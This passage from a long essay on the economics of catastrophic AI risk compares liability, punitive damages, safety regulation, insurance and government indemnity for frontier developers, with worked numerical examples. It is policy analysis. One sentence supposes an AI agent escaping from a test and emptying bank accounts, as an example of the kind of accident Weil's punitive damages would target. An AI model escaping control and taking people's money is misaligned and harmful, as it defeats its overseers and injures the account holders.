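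Trout argues that developers neglect the rarer and larger dangers. He cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples included common problems, such as biased decisions, about the same share answered "more" or "much more", but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this to suggest that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence against the market, however, because respondents compared current research with what they wanted and did not say which other arrangement would produce more of it.

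Some evidence also supports Zhang. Thayer reports in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic delayed releasing its Mythos model because the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Many of the people at risk would not have been Anthropic's customers, so a developer can hold back a model to protect people other than its customers. But Thayer doesn't establish that market forces caused the delay. Anthropic's managers might have acted from conscience or from fear of lawsuits and new laws, and one company's delay does not show that such restraint is automatic or continuous.

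### Miller's argument from the weak points of markets

James Miller has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. In his essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he argues that AI risk exploits the weaknesses of markets. He addresses people who already believe that AI smarter than humans would be an existential risk, and says they should worry about where markets are leading even if they normally defend markets.

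Miller starts with a bakery that makes too much noise. Its neighbours can bargain with it, perhaps for money or free bread, and those who mind the noise most can move away. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, too many people suffer for bargaining to work, but even imperfect governments, helped by accurate measurements of air quality, have cleaned up the air and water in almost all the cities of rich countries. Pollution that affects the whole world is harder to deal with because governments have to cooperate. Miller thinks it is harder still when the damage comes long after the benefits because, like Tabarrok, he believes politicians have little reason to prevent distant harm.

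Miller then supposes that people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful, that nobody knows when its effects will appear, and that politicians do not understand how it works. He thinks AI risk has all these features, and that AI also offers trillions of dollars in profit. An engineer who expects AI to kill everyone can still justify staying in the job, because the company would otherwise hire someone almost as good. Miller concludes that competition could keep the industry going even if everyone in it saw the danger and would give up a lot of wealth to reduce it.

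Most of these difficulties affect governments as well as markets, as Miller admits when he calls it unrealistic to expect politicians to steer markets towards long-term goals. He tentatively proposes letting the existing AI companies collude so that they can slow down together. He accepts that this would raise their profits and reduce innovation, and that the companies might become too powerful or even take over the world. He avoids the nirvana fallacy by comparing this danger with that of an unrestrained race, and he suggests that collusion could be the lesser evil. But he doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is, and one commenter replied that collusion would probably fail because each company would have a large incentive to cheat.

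The same commenter raised the history of nuclear weapons. These weapons create radioactive waste and could destroy most cities in the developed world through an accident or an escalating war, so in theory governments should have agreed not to build any. Instead, governments built huge arsenals and have never cut them below the level of assured destruction. The commenter found it hard to see how governments that failed to coordinate on nuclear weapons could coordinate to remove the risks of AI.

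This is a serious objection to any plan that requires rival states to give up a military advantage. It has less force against controls within a country, as the commenter seemed to recognise. Private companies cannot freely buy plutonium, and the commenter thought the most powerful AI hardware would probably need similar controls. When someone hoped this meant governments could slow AI down, the commenter answered that the work would move to government laboratories with more money and better security, and would probably speed up. Another participant doubted anyone could control ordinary AI chips so tightly, since people use them for many other things. The arsenals are evidence of government failure, but they do not show that a market would have handled nuclear weapons better.

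### Whether everything that exists is efficient

Demsetz suggested that a market may be missing because it would cost more than it is worth. A critic can object that some cost can be found to explain any missing market, so Demsetz's method would justify whatever exists. The economist Peter Leeson accepts that conclusion in *Logic is a harsh mistress* (2019), and lists Demsetz's 1969 article among the forerunners of his argument. He reasons that if people always do the best they can within their constraints, they would already have replaced any institution worth the cost of replacing. He concludes that every observed institution is efficient, including American farm subsidies, autocracy in Turkmenistan and witch trials in Ghana.

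Leeson is consistent, but his conclusion doesn't help a defender of the market. By his reasoning, if having no AI licensing agency is efficient today, having one will be efficient once a legislature creates it. Leeson still believes that people can improve the world by loosening the constraints they face, for example by publishing a book that shows citizens what they would gain from a reform. On that view, the argument about AI stays much the same, except that it is now about which constraints people can loosen and what they would have to give up to do so.

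Demsetz's method does not require Leeson's conclusion, because the practical alternative closest to the ideal may be one that nobody has tried. People can fail to make a deal even when it would be worth its cost. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, gave the example of a developer who needs many plots of land for one project. Suppose the project would be worth $5 million more than the land's present uses. Each owner knows the project cannot go ahead without his plot, so each can demand the entire $5 million, and they may never agree. A larger gain gives them more reason to agree but also more to fight over. Arrow noted that states use compulsory purchase to avoid such losses. He also thought that failures to reach mutually beneficial agreements were perhaps most common in international relations, so governments can fail in this way as well as companies.

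Economists give a more precise answer using the idea of constrained efficiency. A market is constrained inefficient if some intervention could make people better off even when the government knows no more than insurers do about how careful people are. In *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz (1990) agree with Demsetz that carelessness and incomplete insurance do not by themselves prove inefficiency, but they show that markets with moral hazard are generally constrained inefficient.

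The problem arises because one insurer's policy can increase another insurer's losses. Someone with generous hospital insurance has less to lose from drinking too much, so he may drink more and crash his car more often. Suppose better hospital cover is worth $50 a year more to each customer than it costs to provide, but the extra drinking adds $80 to each customer's expected car claims. The car insurer cannot see how much any one customer drinks, so buying the better hospital cover does not raise that customer's own car premium. When everyone buys it, everyone's car premium rises by $80, and each customer ends up $30 worse off. The hospital insurer ignores this because the losses fall on a different company. A tax on alcohol could reduce the drinking without anyone observing who drinks too much.

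Earlier economists had argued that competitive insurers strike the right balance between protecting customers and keeping them careful. Arnott and Stiglitz call that argument "simply wrong" except in special cases, such as an economy with one kind of accident and one consumer good in which each person buys all his insurance from one company. Their proof avoids the error of supposing that people could be different, since it leaves customers as careless as before. It also weakens Demsetz's comparison between moral hazard and the cost of mining iron ore, because a mining company pays its own digging costs, while a hospital insurer leaves part of the cost of its policies to a car insurer.

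AI accidents that injure strangers involve a simpler externality. No market in that risk exists because it would cost a developer too much to bargain in advance with everyone its model might harm. But it doesn't follow that a tax, a liability rule or a mandatory test would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

Public choice theory offers a reply to the proof. The imaginary planner in Arnott and Stiglitz knows how people will respond to each tax and sets the taxes to make them as well off as possible. Real legislators may want revenue or the support of brewers, and may misjudge how much a tax would reduce drinking. If lobbying, collection and mistakes cost $40 per customer in the example, the tax would do more harm than the $30 loss it was meant to prevent. Arnott and Stiglitz acknowledge this limitation when they call the market "potentially" inefficient, "assuming no costs of government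 intervention". Their proof shows that an ideal government could improve on the market, but not that a real one would. Oliver Williamson later built that further question into his test of feasible improvement.

Defenders of liability face the same objection. The proofs that liability leads to efficient care assume that courts apply the law as intended, and courts are part of the state. Judges have limited time and information, and legislators who listen to AI companies can restrict the damages that courts may award. An advocate of liability who asks how a licensing agency would behave in practice has to answer the same question about the courts and the legislature.

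## Developers who could not pay for the harm

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. It then has too little reason to take care, however well the courts work. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that costs other people $100,000 exactly like one that costs them $30,000, because he loses the same amount either way. Shavell also gave the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only what it owns. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on making it safe.

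### How limited assets weaken liability

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, put the problem in a compact form. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

But a company with assets a can lose no more than a, so it minimises:

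x + p(x) · min(h, a)

Here min(h, a) is the smaller of h and a. A company that owns at least h takes the right amount of care, but one that owns less takes too little, and the less it owns, the less care it takes.

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer has assets of $100 billion. A $3 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion to $500 million, and it declines to spend the $3 billion. The precaution would save the developer money only if it had more than $600 billion to lose.

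Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases the model. With the precaution, the model costs society $8 billion, made up of $3 billion for the precaution and $5 billion in remaining expected harm. Without it, the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in damages. A developer that stood to gain $4 billion would release the model without the precaution, although the expected harm would be $10 billion. This would be less of a problem if the model also brought customers large benefits that the developer could not charge for, as Arrow argued inventions often do.

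The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees it from liability. If the $3 billion precaution counted as due care, the developer in the example would avoid $1 billion in expected liability by taking it. The developer would still decline, but the precaution would be worth taking once it had $300 billion at stake, rather than $600 billion under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precaution was required and victims being able to prove that the developer did not take it.

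As Trout discusses, the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that a company that would lose everything in a disaster is partly paying for care with money it might have lost anyway, so care is effectively cheaper for it. In theory, a poor company could even take too much care. Shavell notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. It is tiny in the example, where a developer that buys the precaution has $97 billion left to lose instead of $100 billion, which lowers its expected loss by another $15 million.

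According to Trout, studies of environmental hazards, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling and bankruptcy, provide strong evidence that judgment-proofness affects real companies. Whether it matters for frontier developers depends on how much they own and how much harm they might do.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In December 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because he takes it to be the most coverage one company can buy from commercial insurers. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, but some companies hold several. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but says it did not fund his research.

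Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere did much worse. Cohere's annualised revenue was about $100 million, and such companies' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and employees' knowledge. Algorithms and brands can be hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and employees can leave. Trout thought it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt these startups and leave victims with only part of what they were owed.

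He considered Elon Musk's xAI much safer, because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of the world's richest man. But shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts. Musk's fortune would help the victims only if he chose to put more money in, or if a court made him pay. Shavell lists such a court order, known as piercing the corporate veil, among the remedies for judgment-proofness. Limited liability also casts some doubt on the result for the largest companies, since any of them could try to train its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets.

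OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, and reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 after losing an estimated $5 billion the year before. He thought either company might be able to raise $20 billion from investors, but investors might also panic and try to sell.

Both companies have grown much larger since then. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026), and Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). Either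 company could now probably find $20 billion, although revenue is not cash in hand and investors might be less willing to invest after a serious accident.

A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets that Trout reported for any of these companies. OpenAI would also no longer be worth $1.4 trillion after causing such a disaster, so victims would probably receive only a fraction of their losses. But owners may have a stronger incentive to prevent the disaster than those net assets suggest. If they expect to lose a company worth $1.4 trillion, they would want the $3 billion precaution in the worked example. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, however, halving a 1% risk would be worth $50 billion to society and only about $7 billion to the owners.

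Even the largest developer could not be made to pay for human extinction, because no court would be left to award damages and no victim left to receive them. Liability would therefore add nothing to the developer's existing reasons for care. The wish to stay alive gives the people who run the company a real incentive to be careful, but their lives are a very small part of what would be lost.

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the distortion insurers could do most to correct, and wrote that this "came as a surprise". He had earlier treated it as the industry's main problem, but now thinks others, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much. He also criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits and everything managers value besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even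 $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

He tested $20 billion because insurers could cover it, but a catastrophe might cost far more. His result suggests that compulsory insurance of that size would add little to what the richest developers already have at stake, but it does not show that they could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion one. The smaller accident accounts for $200 million of expected harm and the larger one for $1 billion, so a developer could pass the test and still be unable to pay for the accident that accounts for most of the expected harm.

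### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to make developers pay for those larger risks. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes in catastrophes so severe that compensation would not be feasible. He would "pull forward" the cost through punitive damages, which courts order on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that pointed to a much larger danger, the developer would pay for both the harm done and the catastrophe risked.

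Suppose a developer releases a system with a 2% chance of causing a $500 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. If courts added $50 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the 2% chance of paying it would give the developer an added expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

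But a $50 billion award would bankrupt most startups, so they would still be judgment-proof. Weil's wider plan addresses part of this problem. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave that February, lists punitive damages alongside strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. Trout cites Weil's forthcoming article *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, which treats limited assets as the main distortion in the industry. Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after the developer's own assets run out, so that the developer still has everything it owns at stake. But if insurers will cover no more than $20 billion, a startup with few assets still could not pay a $50 billion award.

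Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a chatbot libels someone, the fix probably does nothing to prevent a pandemic, so the developer would owe only ordinary compensation. If an AI agent escapes from a test and empties a few bank accounts, the precaution that would have stopped it might also prevent a much greater harm.

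Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections:

- This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented. It might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and it would require a major change across the whole of tort law.
- Smaller harms that go together with the uninsurable ones may be hard to find.
- Courts would have to estimate how closely the two are connected, and their estimates would probably be improvised, inconsistent and poorly informed.
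- The damages would send developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety.

The shortage of suitable smaller harms seems the most serious of these problems, because the first major accident could be the catastrophe itself. Weil also concedes that heavy damages for small accidents could lead companies to eliminate those accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He calls this a Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

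The complaint about courts' estimates is weaker, because any scheme that charges for an unprecedented catastrophe needs an estimate of its probability. Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers in return for a compulsory fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers. These experts would know more than a jury, but they would still have to guess the probability.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil wrote that most objections came from people who doubted the catastrophic risk or the political prospects of his plan. Trout takes the risk seriously but doubts that the mechanism would work. Weil's concession about lost warnings does not address the objections about courts and lawyers, and his 2026 talk still included punitive damages.

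### Rules set in advance

If a developer could not pay for a disaster, the state could require precautions beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

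Developers' limited assets are a reason to regulate frontier AI, and so is their chance of escaping a lawsuit, since victims may be unable to show whose system harmed them. But developers probably know their own models better than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability. Liability may also have lower administrative costs, because courts have to act only when someone sues, while inspectors have to check even developers who never cause an accident. Shavell thought that the state should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and developing a model that could cause mass death seems to be one of them.

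A rule set in advance can work even if the developer has few assets. In the worked example, the law could bar the developer from releasing its model until it had taken the $3 billion precaution. Fines would be a weaker threat, because a company that cannot pay damages cannot pay a large fine either. Shavell suggests that the fear of prison might deter people who have too little money to lose, but he notes that criminal punishment is costly for society.

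Even a well-chosen safety rule would solve only part of the problem, because a developer that obeys it still does not bear the full cost of the remaining risk. After taking the precaution, the developer in the example would expect to pay $3.5 billion, including damages, while the cost to society would be $8 billion. It would therefore release a model that earned it $5 billion, even if nobody else benefited.

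The state could instead admit only developers with a minimum level of assets. Shavell shows that this keeps out the companies with the least reason to be careful, but also some whose activities are worth the risk. In his model, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the full harm. A minimum of just over $600 billion would give every permitted developer in the example a reason to take the precaution. But it might also limit the industry to a few very large companies, the ones that critics of regulation expect to capture a licensing agency.

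Officials also have to choose the right precaution. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that regulators know too little about the risk, and that injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, either liability or regulation could be better, and using both was generally better than using one alone. Suppose officials have to choose between the effective precaution and another that also costs $3 billion but does nothing. The right choice would gain society $2 billion, and the wrong one would lose it $3 billion. The rule would be worth having only if officials chose correctly more than 60% of the time, before counting the agency's cost.

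The case for combining liability and regulation doesn't settle which should play the larger role. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) disputes the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrives. The larger the share of the risk that developers could never pay for, the more Weil's position depends on punitive damages working, while the view he disputes depends on officials writing good rules.

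### Governments that could not pay either

Trout notes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. Neither a government nor a startup could pay for human extinction. A rich government could pay for a $20 billion accident and might be able to borrow enough to pay for a $1 trillion one, although taxpayers, including the victims, would bear the cost.

Even when a government could pay, the official who made the mistake seldom does, and victims may be unable to sue the agency. In the 1984 Varig Airlines case, the United States Supreme Court rejected claims that the Federal Aviation Administration had been negligent in certifying a Boeing 707 on which a fire killed most of the passengers. The court held that the agency's decision about how closely to check manufacturers' work was a policy judgement, which federal law protected from lawsuits.

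In Shavell's model, an injurer with almost nothing to lose takes no care. That prediction would be absurd if applied to every regulator, since officials may care about safety, their careers and their own lives, but the people who run AI companies may care about these things too. Someone who assumes that officials have a conscience but judges developers only by their assets is comparing an ideal government with a real market. A critic of regulation must also show more than that officials do not pay for their mistakes, because the developer in the worked example would pay for only a tenth of the harm. The official would not receive the profits from releasing the model, so even a modest concern for safety might lead him to demand a precaution that the developer would refuse, though lobbying or military ambitions could give him a reason not to demand it.

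## Harms that insurers will not cover

A harm is uninsurable when private insurers will not cover it at any price the insured would pay, because it is too large, too correlated or too hard to price. Advocates of state action cite such harms as a market failure. Demsetz's reply to Arrow challenges this argument, because a policy may be missing when it would cost more than it is worth, just as iron ore is left in the ground when mining it would not pay.

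This argument works well when whoever goes without insurance also bears the loss. Suppose a developer's $1 billion data centre has a 1% chance of burning down this year. With insurance, the developer would spend less on preventing fires, and the chance would rise to 2%. An insurer would have to charge $20 million for expected losses and perhaps $2 million for expenses. If the developer would pay no more than $15 million, even counting what it would save on fire prevention, it goes uninsured, and nobody else is worse off.

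The argument is weaker when a developer imposes the risk on strangers. The developer in the earlier example owns $100 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. An insurer that covered all the harm would have to charge at least $10 billion. Without insurance the developer expects to lose only $1 billion, so it would refuse the policy even if the insurer had no expenses and insurance did not make anyone careless. An economist can learn from this refusal what the policy is worth to the developer, but not what it is worth to the people who would suffer the other $9 billion of expected harm.

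Those people could insure their own lives and property, but this would do little to make the developer careful. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out that health and life insurers do not ordinarily charge customers more for using dangerous products, and do not monitor which products they use. An insurer that covers the manufacturer has much more reason to inspect the product.

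Advocates of a state requirement that developers buy cover still have to show that it would be worth the cost. Someone would have to price the cover and stop the insured from becoming careless, and that might cost more than the harm it prevented.

### What makes a harm insurable

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern the risk itself: losses should happen at random, their frequency should be predictable, their average size should be predictable, the largest possible loss should be bearable, and the customer should not know much more about the risk than the insurer. The other four are that premiums should be adequate, limits on cover should be acceptable, and the cover should be both consistent with public policy and legal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation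 and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies these criteria to AI. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the paper, which recommends Fathom's plan for licensed AI auditors.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of the nine criteria for insurability, had trouble with five and passed one. CSIS consistently lists the largest possible loss and the customer's superior knowledge among the failed criteria, but it gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The discrepancy hardly matters for catastrophic AI harm, because nobody has a record from which to estimate either.

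Large losses are much harder to insure when they happen together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million through a faulty AI model. If their losses are independent, an insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it can charge each customer a little over $10,000. If they all use the same model, and any failure hits all of them at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer has to keep about $10 billion available. If that capital costs 5% a year, it adds $500 million to the insurer's annual costs and raises the premium to about $60,000 per customer.

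Developers know things about their models that insurers do not. Those with the most dangerous models have the most reason to buy cover, and an insurer that cannot tell them from the rest will charge too little. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis in which the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate models released only to selected users, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people overstate the problem of missing loss data. Every new risk lacks such data at first, and insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear plant. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little data but estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000.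 This favours insurers over officials, but it is only one case, and reactors changed more slowly than AI models do. Trout accepts that the speed of change is a real obstacle.

Good risk estimates would not make the most extreme AI harms insurable, because insurers might not survive to pay the claims. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms civilisation as a whole.

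### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most business policies written before generative AI do not mention it, so they may cover losses that their premiums did not account for. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have started to remove it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, wrote exclusions that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

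CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and it cites a report in The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Bloomberg Law mentions a review of filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-year. These figures overstate the retreat if readers treat each filing as a refusal to cover AI risks. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the right to use it, but the insurer may choose not to. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

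The trade press, however, suggests that the use of AI exclusions is growing. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) later reported a warning from the head of the broker Marsh that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

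Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, and they concern ordinary losses such as libel or bad advice. Frontier developers are also limited in how much cover they can buy. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test of whether developers could pay, so the test overestimated how much cover insurers would sell this industry. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

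Specialist insurers offer even less. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re has a policy that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed target. Bloomberg Law warns that some specialist policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could leave out most of what a frontier developer makes.

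Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and a market for $50 million policies could flourish without covering a catastrophe's losses beyond the first $50 million.

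CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. Its best example is shipping, where nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers without liability insurance. Frontier AI developers face no similar requirement, so an insurer's refusal does not restrain them. They have continued to train models with very little cover, and OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees.

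### Insurers as regulators

Some economists and lawyers hope that insurers could restrain AI developers who had to buy cover. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate risk better than governments because they have better information and lose money when they get it wrong. An agency usually has to decide whether everyone must take a precaution, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for taking it and let each customer decide whether it is worth the cost. Insurers can also inspect premises, teach customers how to avoid accidents and pay for safety research that no single customer would fund.

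Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a gloomier conclusion from cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked for shallow security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals. Trout adds that insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This helped the company in court but made a repeat of the attack more likely.

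Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they agree on some basic protections to require. He also points out that the business is profitable, but this is weak evidence of safety because an insurer can stay profitable by raising premiums as fast as losses grow. His better argument is that even crude premiums rise with the amount of risky activity and so discourage some of it. A developer charged more for each larger model would have a reason to build fewer of them, but the premium would not reward building them more carefully.

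In his 2025 article, Trout proposes a scheme meant to avoid the conditions that made cyber insurers lax. The government would require a few major developers to carry cover for catastrophes only, and would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. With no rivals, this insurer would have no reason to underprice the risk to win customers. It would also benefit from safety research that prevented an accident at any of its members, so it would have more reason than any one developer to fund that research. Trout would bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to check the company that owns it. If the developers would not cooperate, the state could make existing insurers offer cover through a joint company.

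The mutual would have a conflict of interest, since the firms it inspects would own it. Trout thinks that peer pressure would keep this conflict in check, as would the fact that no single member could control the board. But the members might agree on lax standards for everyone, or on strict ones that a smaller rival could not afford. He notes that competition law would stop the mutual from excluding a developer arbitrarily, but a standard that excludes a developer by being too expensive might not look arbitrary.

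The mutual's limited funds are a bigger weakness. Suppose it covers up to $20 billion. It would lose the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it is judgment-proof too. The $3 billion precaution that halves a 1% chance of the larger disaster is worth $5 billion to society but saves the mutual only $100 million. The mutual would insist on cheap precautions and ignore that one, unless it also prevented many smaller accidents. Trout admits that pooling does little for such risks. He values the insurer mainly for the inspections and modelling it would pay for once it had money at stake.

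A legislature would also have to pass the mandate. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described competing proposals in Congress as unlikely to advance in the near term, with liability for frontier AI still unsettled. The law would have to establish liability first, because a developer that doesn't owe damages for an accident has no liability to insure.

### Government cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism

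Governments have sometimes stepped in when private insurers refused to cover very large risks. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers made clear they would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. Today, each operator carries private insurance for the first layer of damage. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer, through charges due only after the accident. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers. The act also caps the industry's liability, so victims of an accident that exceeded the cap would depend on Congress to approve more money.

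The second layer gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. The fees for federal indemnity did much less to encourage safety. As Trout explained in his 2024 paper, the government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could therefore lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. At $30 a megawatt, for example, the operator of a 3,000-megawatt plant would pay $90,000 a year, even if it spent $50 million on better training and backup pumps.

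The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism cover or left the market. Banks often required terrorism insurance before they would lend, so major construction projects stalled. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made the federal government a reinsurer, meaning an insurer of insurers. If the treasury secretary certifies an attack, insurers bear the losses up to a set amount and the government, which charges no premium in advance, pays most of the rest. A July 2026 report by people from insurers, AI developers and the RAND Corporation warned that this arrangement amounts to a subsidy, and cited evidence that it has created moral hazard.

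CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear model for AI. It repeats the July report's sketch of about $500 million in private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. If the pool held $30 billion, the government would still bear about 97% of a $1 trillion disaster. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and private insurers come to cover AI. That looks like Demsetz's free lunch fallacy, because developers and insurers would know about the promise from the first day. If they took less care because of it, the public would face more risk long before anyone made a claim.

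CSIS also doubts that the nuclear model would fit AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unconnected businesses. This doubt applies mostly to insuring those businesses, because a scheme that made only frontier developers liable would have fewer participants than the nuclear one.

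### Trout's risk-priced indemnity

Trout's alternative to Weil's punitive damages is an indemnity that would charge for the top layer according to risk. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the government would take on the liability. An agency would estimate the severity of various disasters, and experts and developers would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey.

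Trout wants to reward the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted, and its score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. If 30% of experts say the risk is above 1% and the group predicted only 20%, they each score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The group predicted 80% for the other answer, so the 70% who gave it each score about −0.13. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest.

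A developer would want to understate the risk of its own models, so Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout sees this as a useful obstacle to collusion, but the exaggerated answers would also be dishonest. He relies more on a large majority of independent experts and on fines for collusion.

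If the estimates were right, the fee would correct the developer's incentives in the running example. The fee would be $10 billion without the $3 billion precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would take the precaution. It would then pay $8 billion in total, which is what the model costs society, and it would pay before any accident could bankrupt it.

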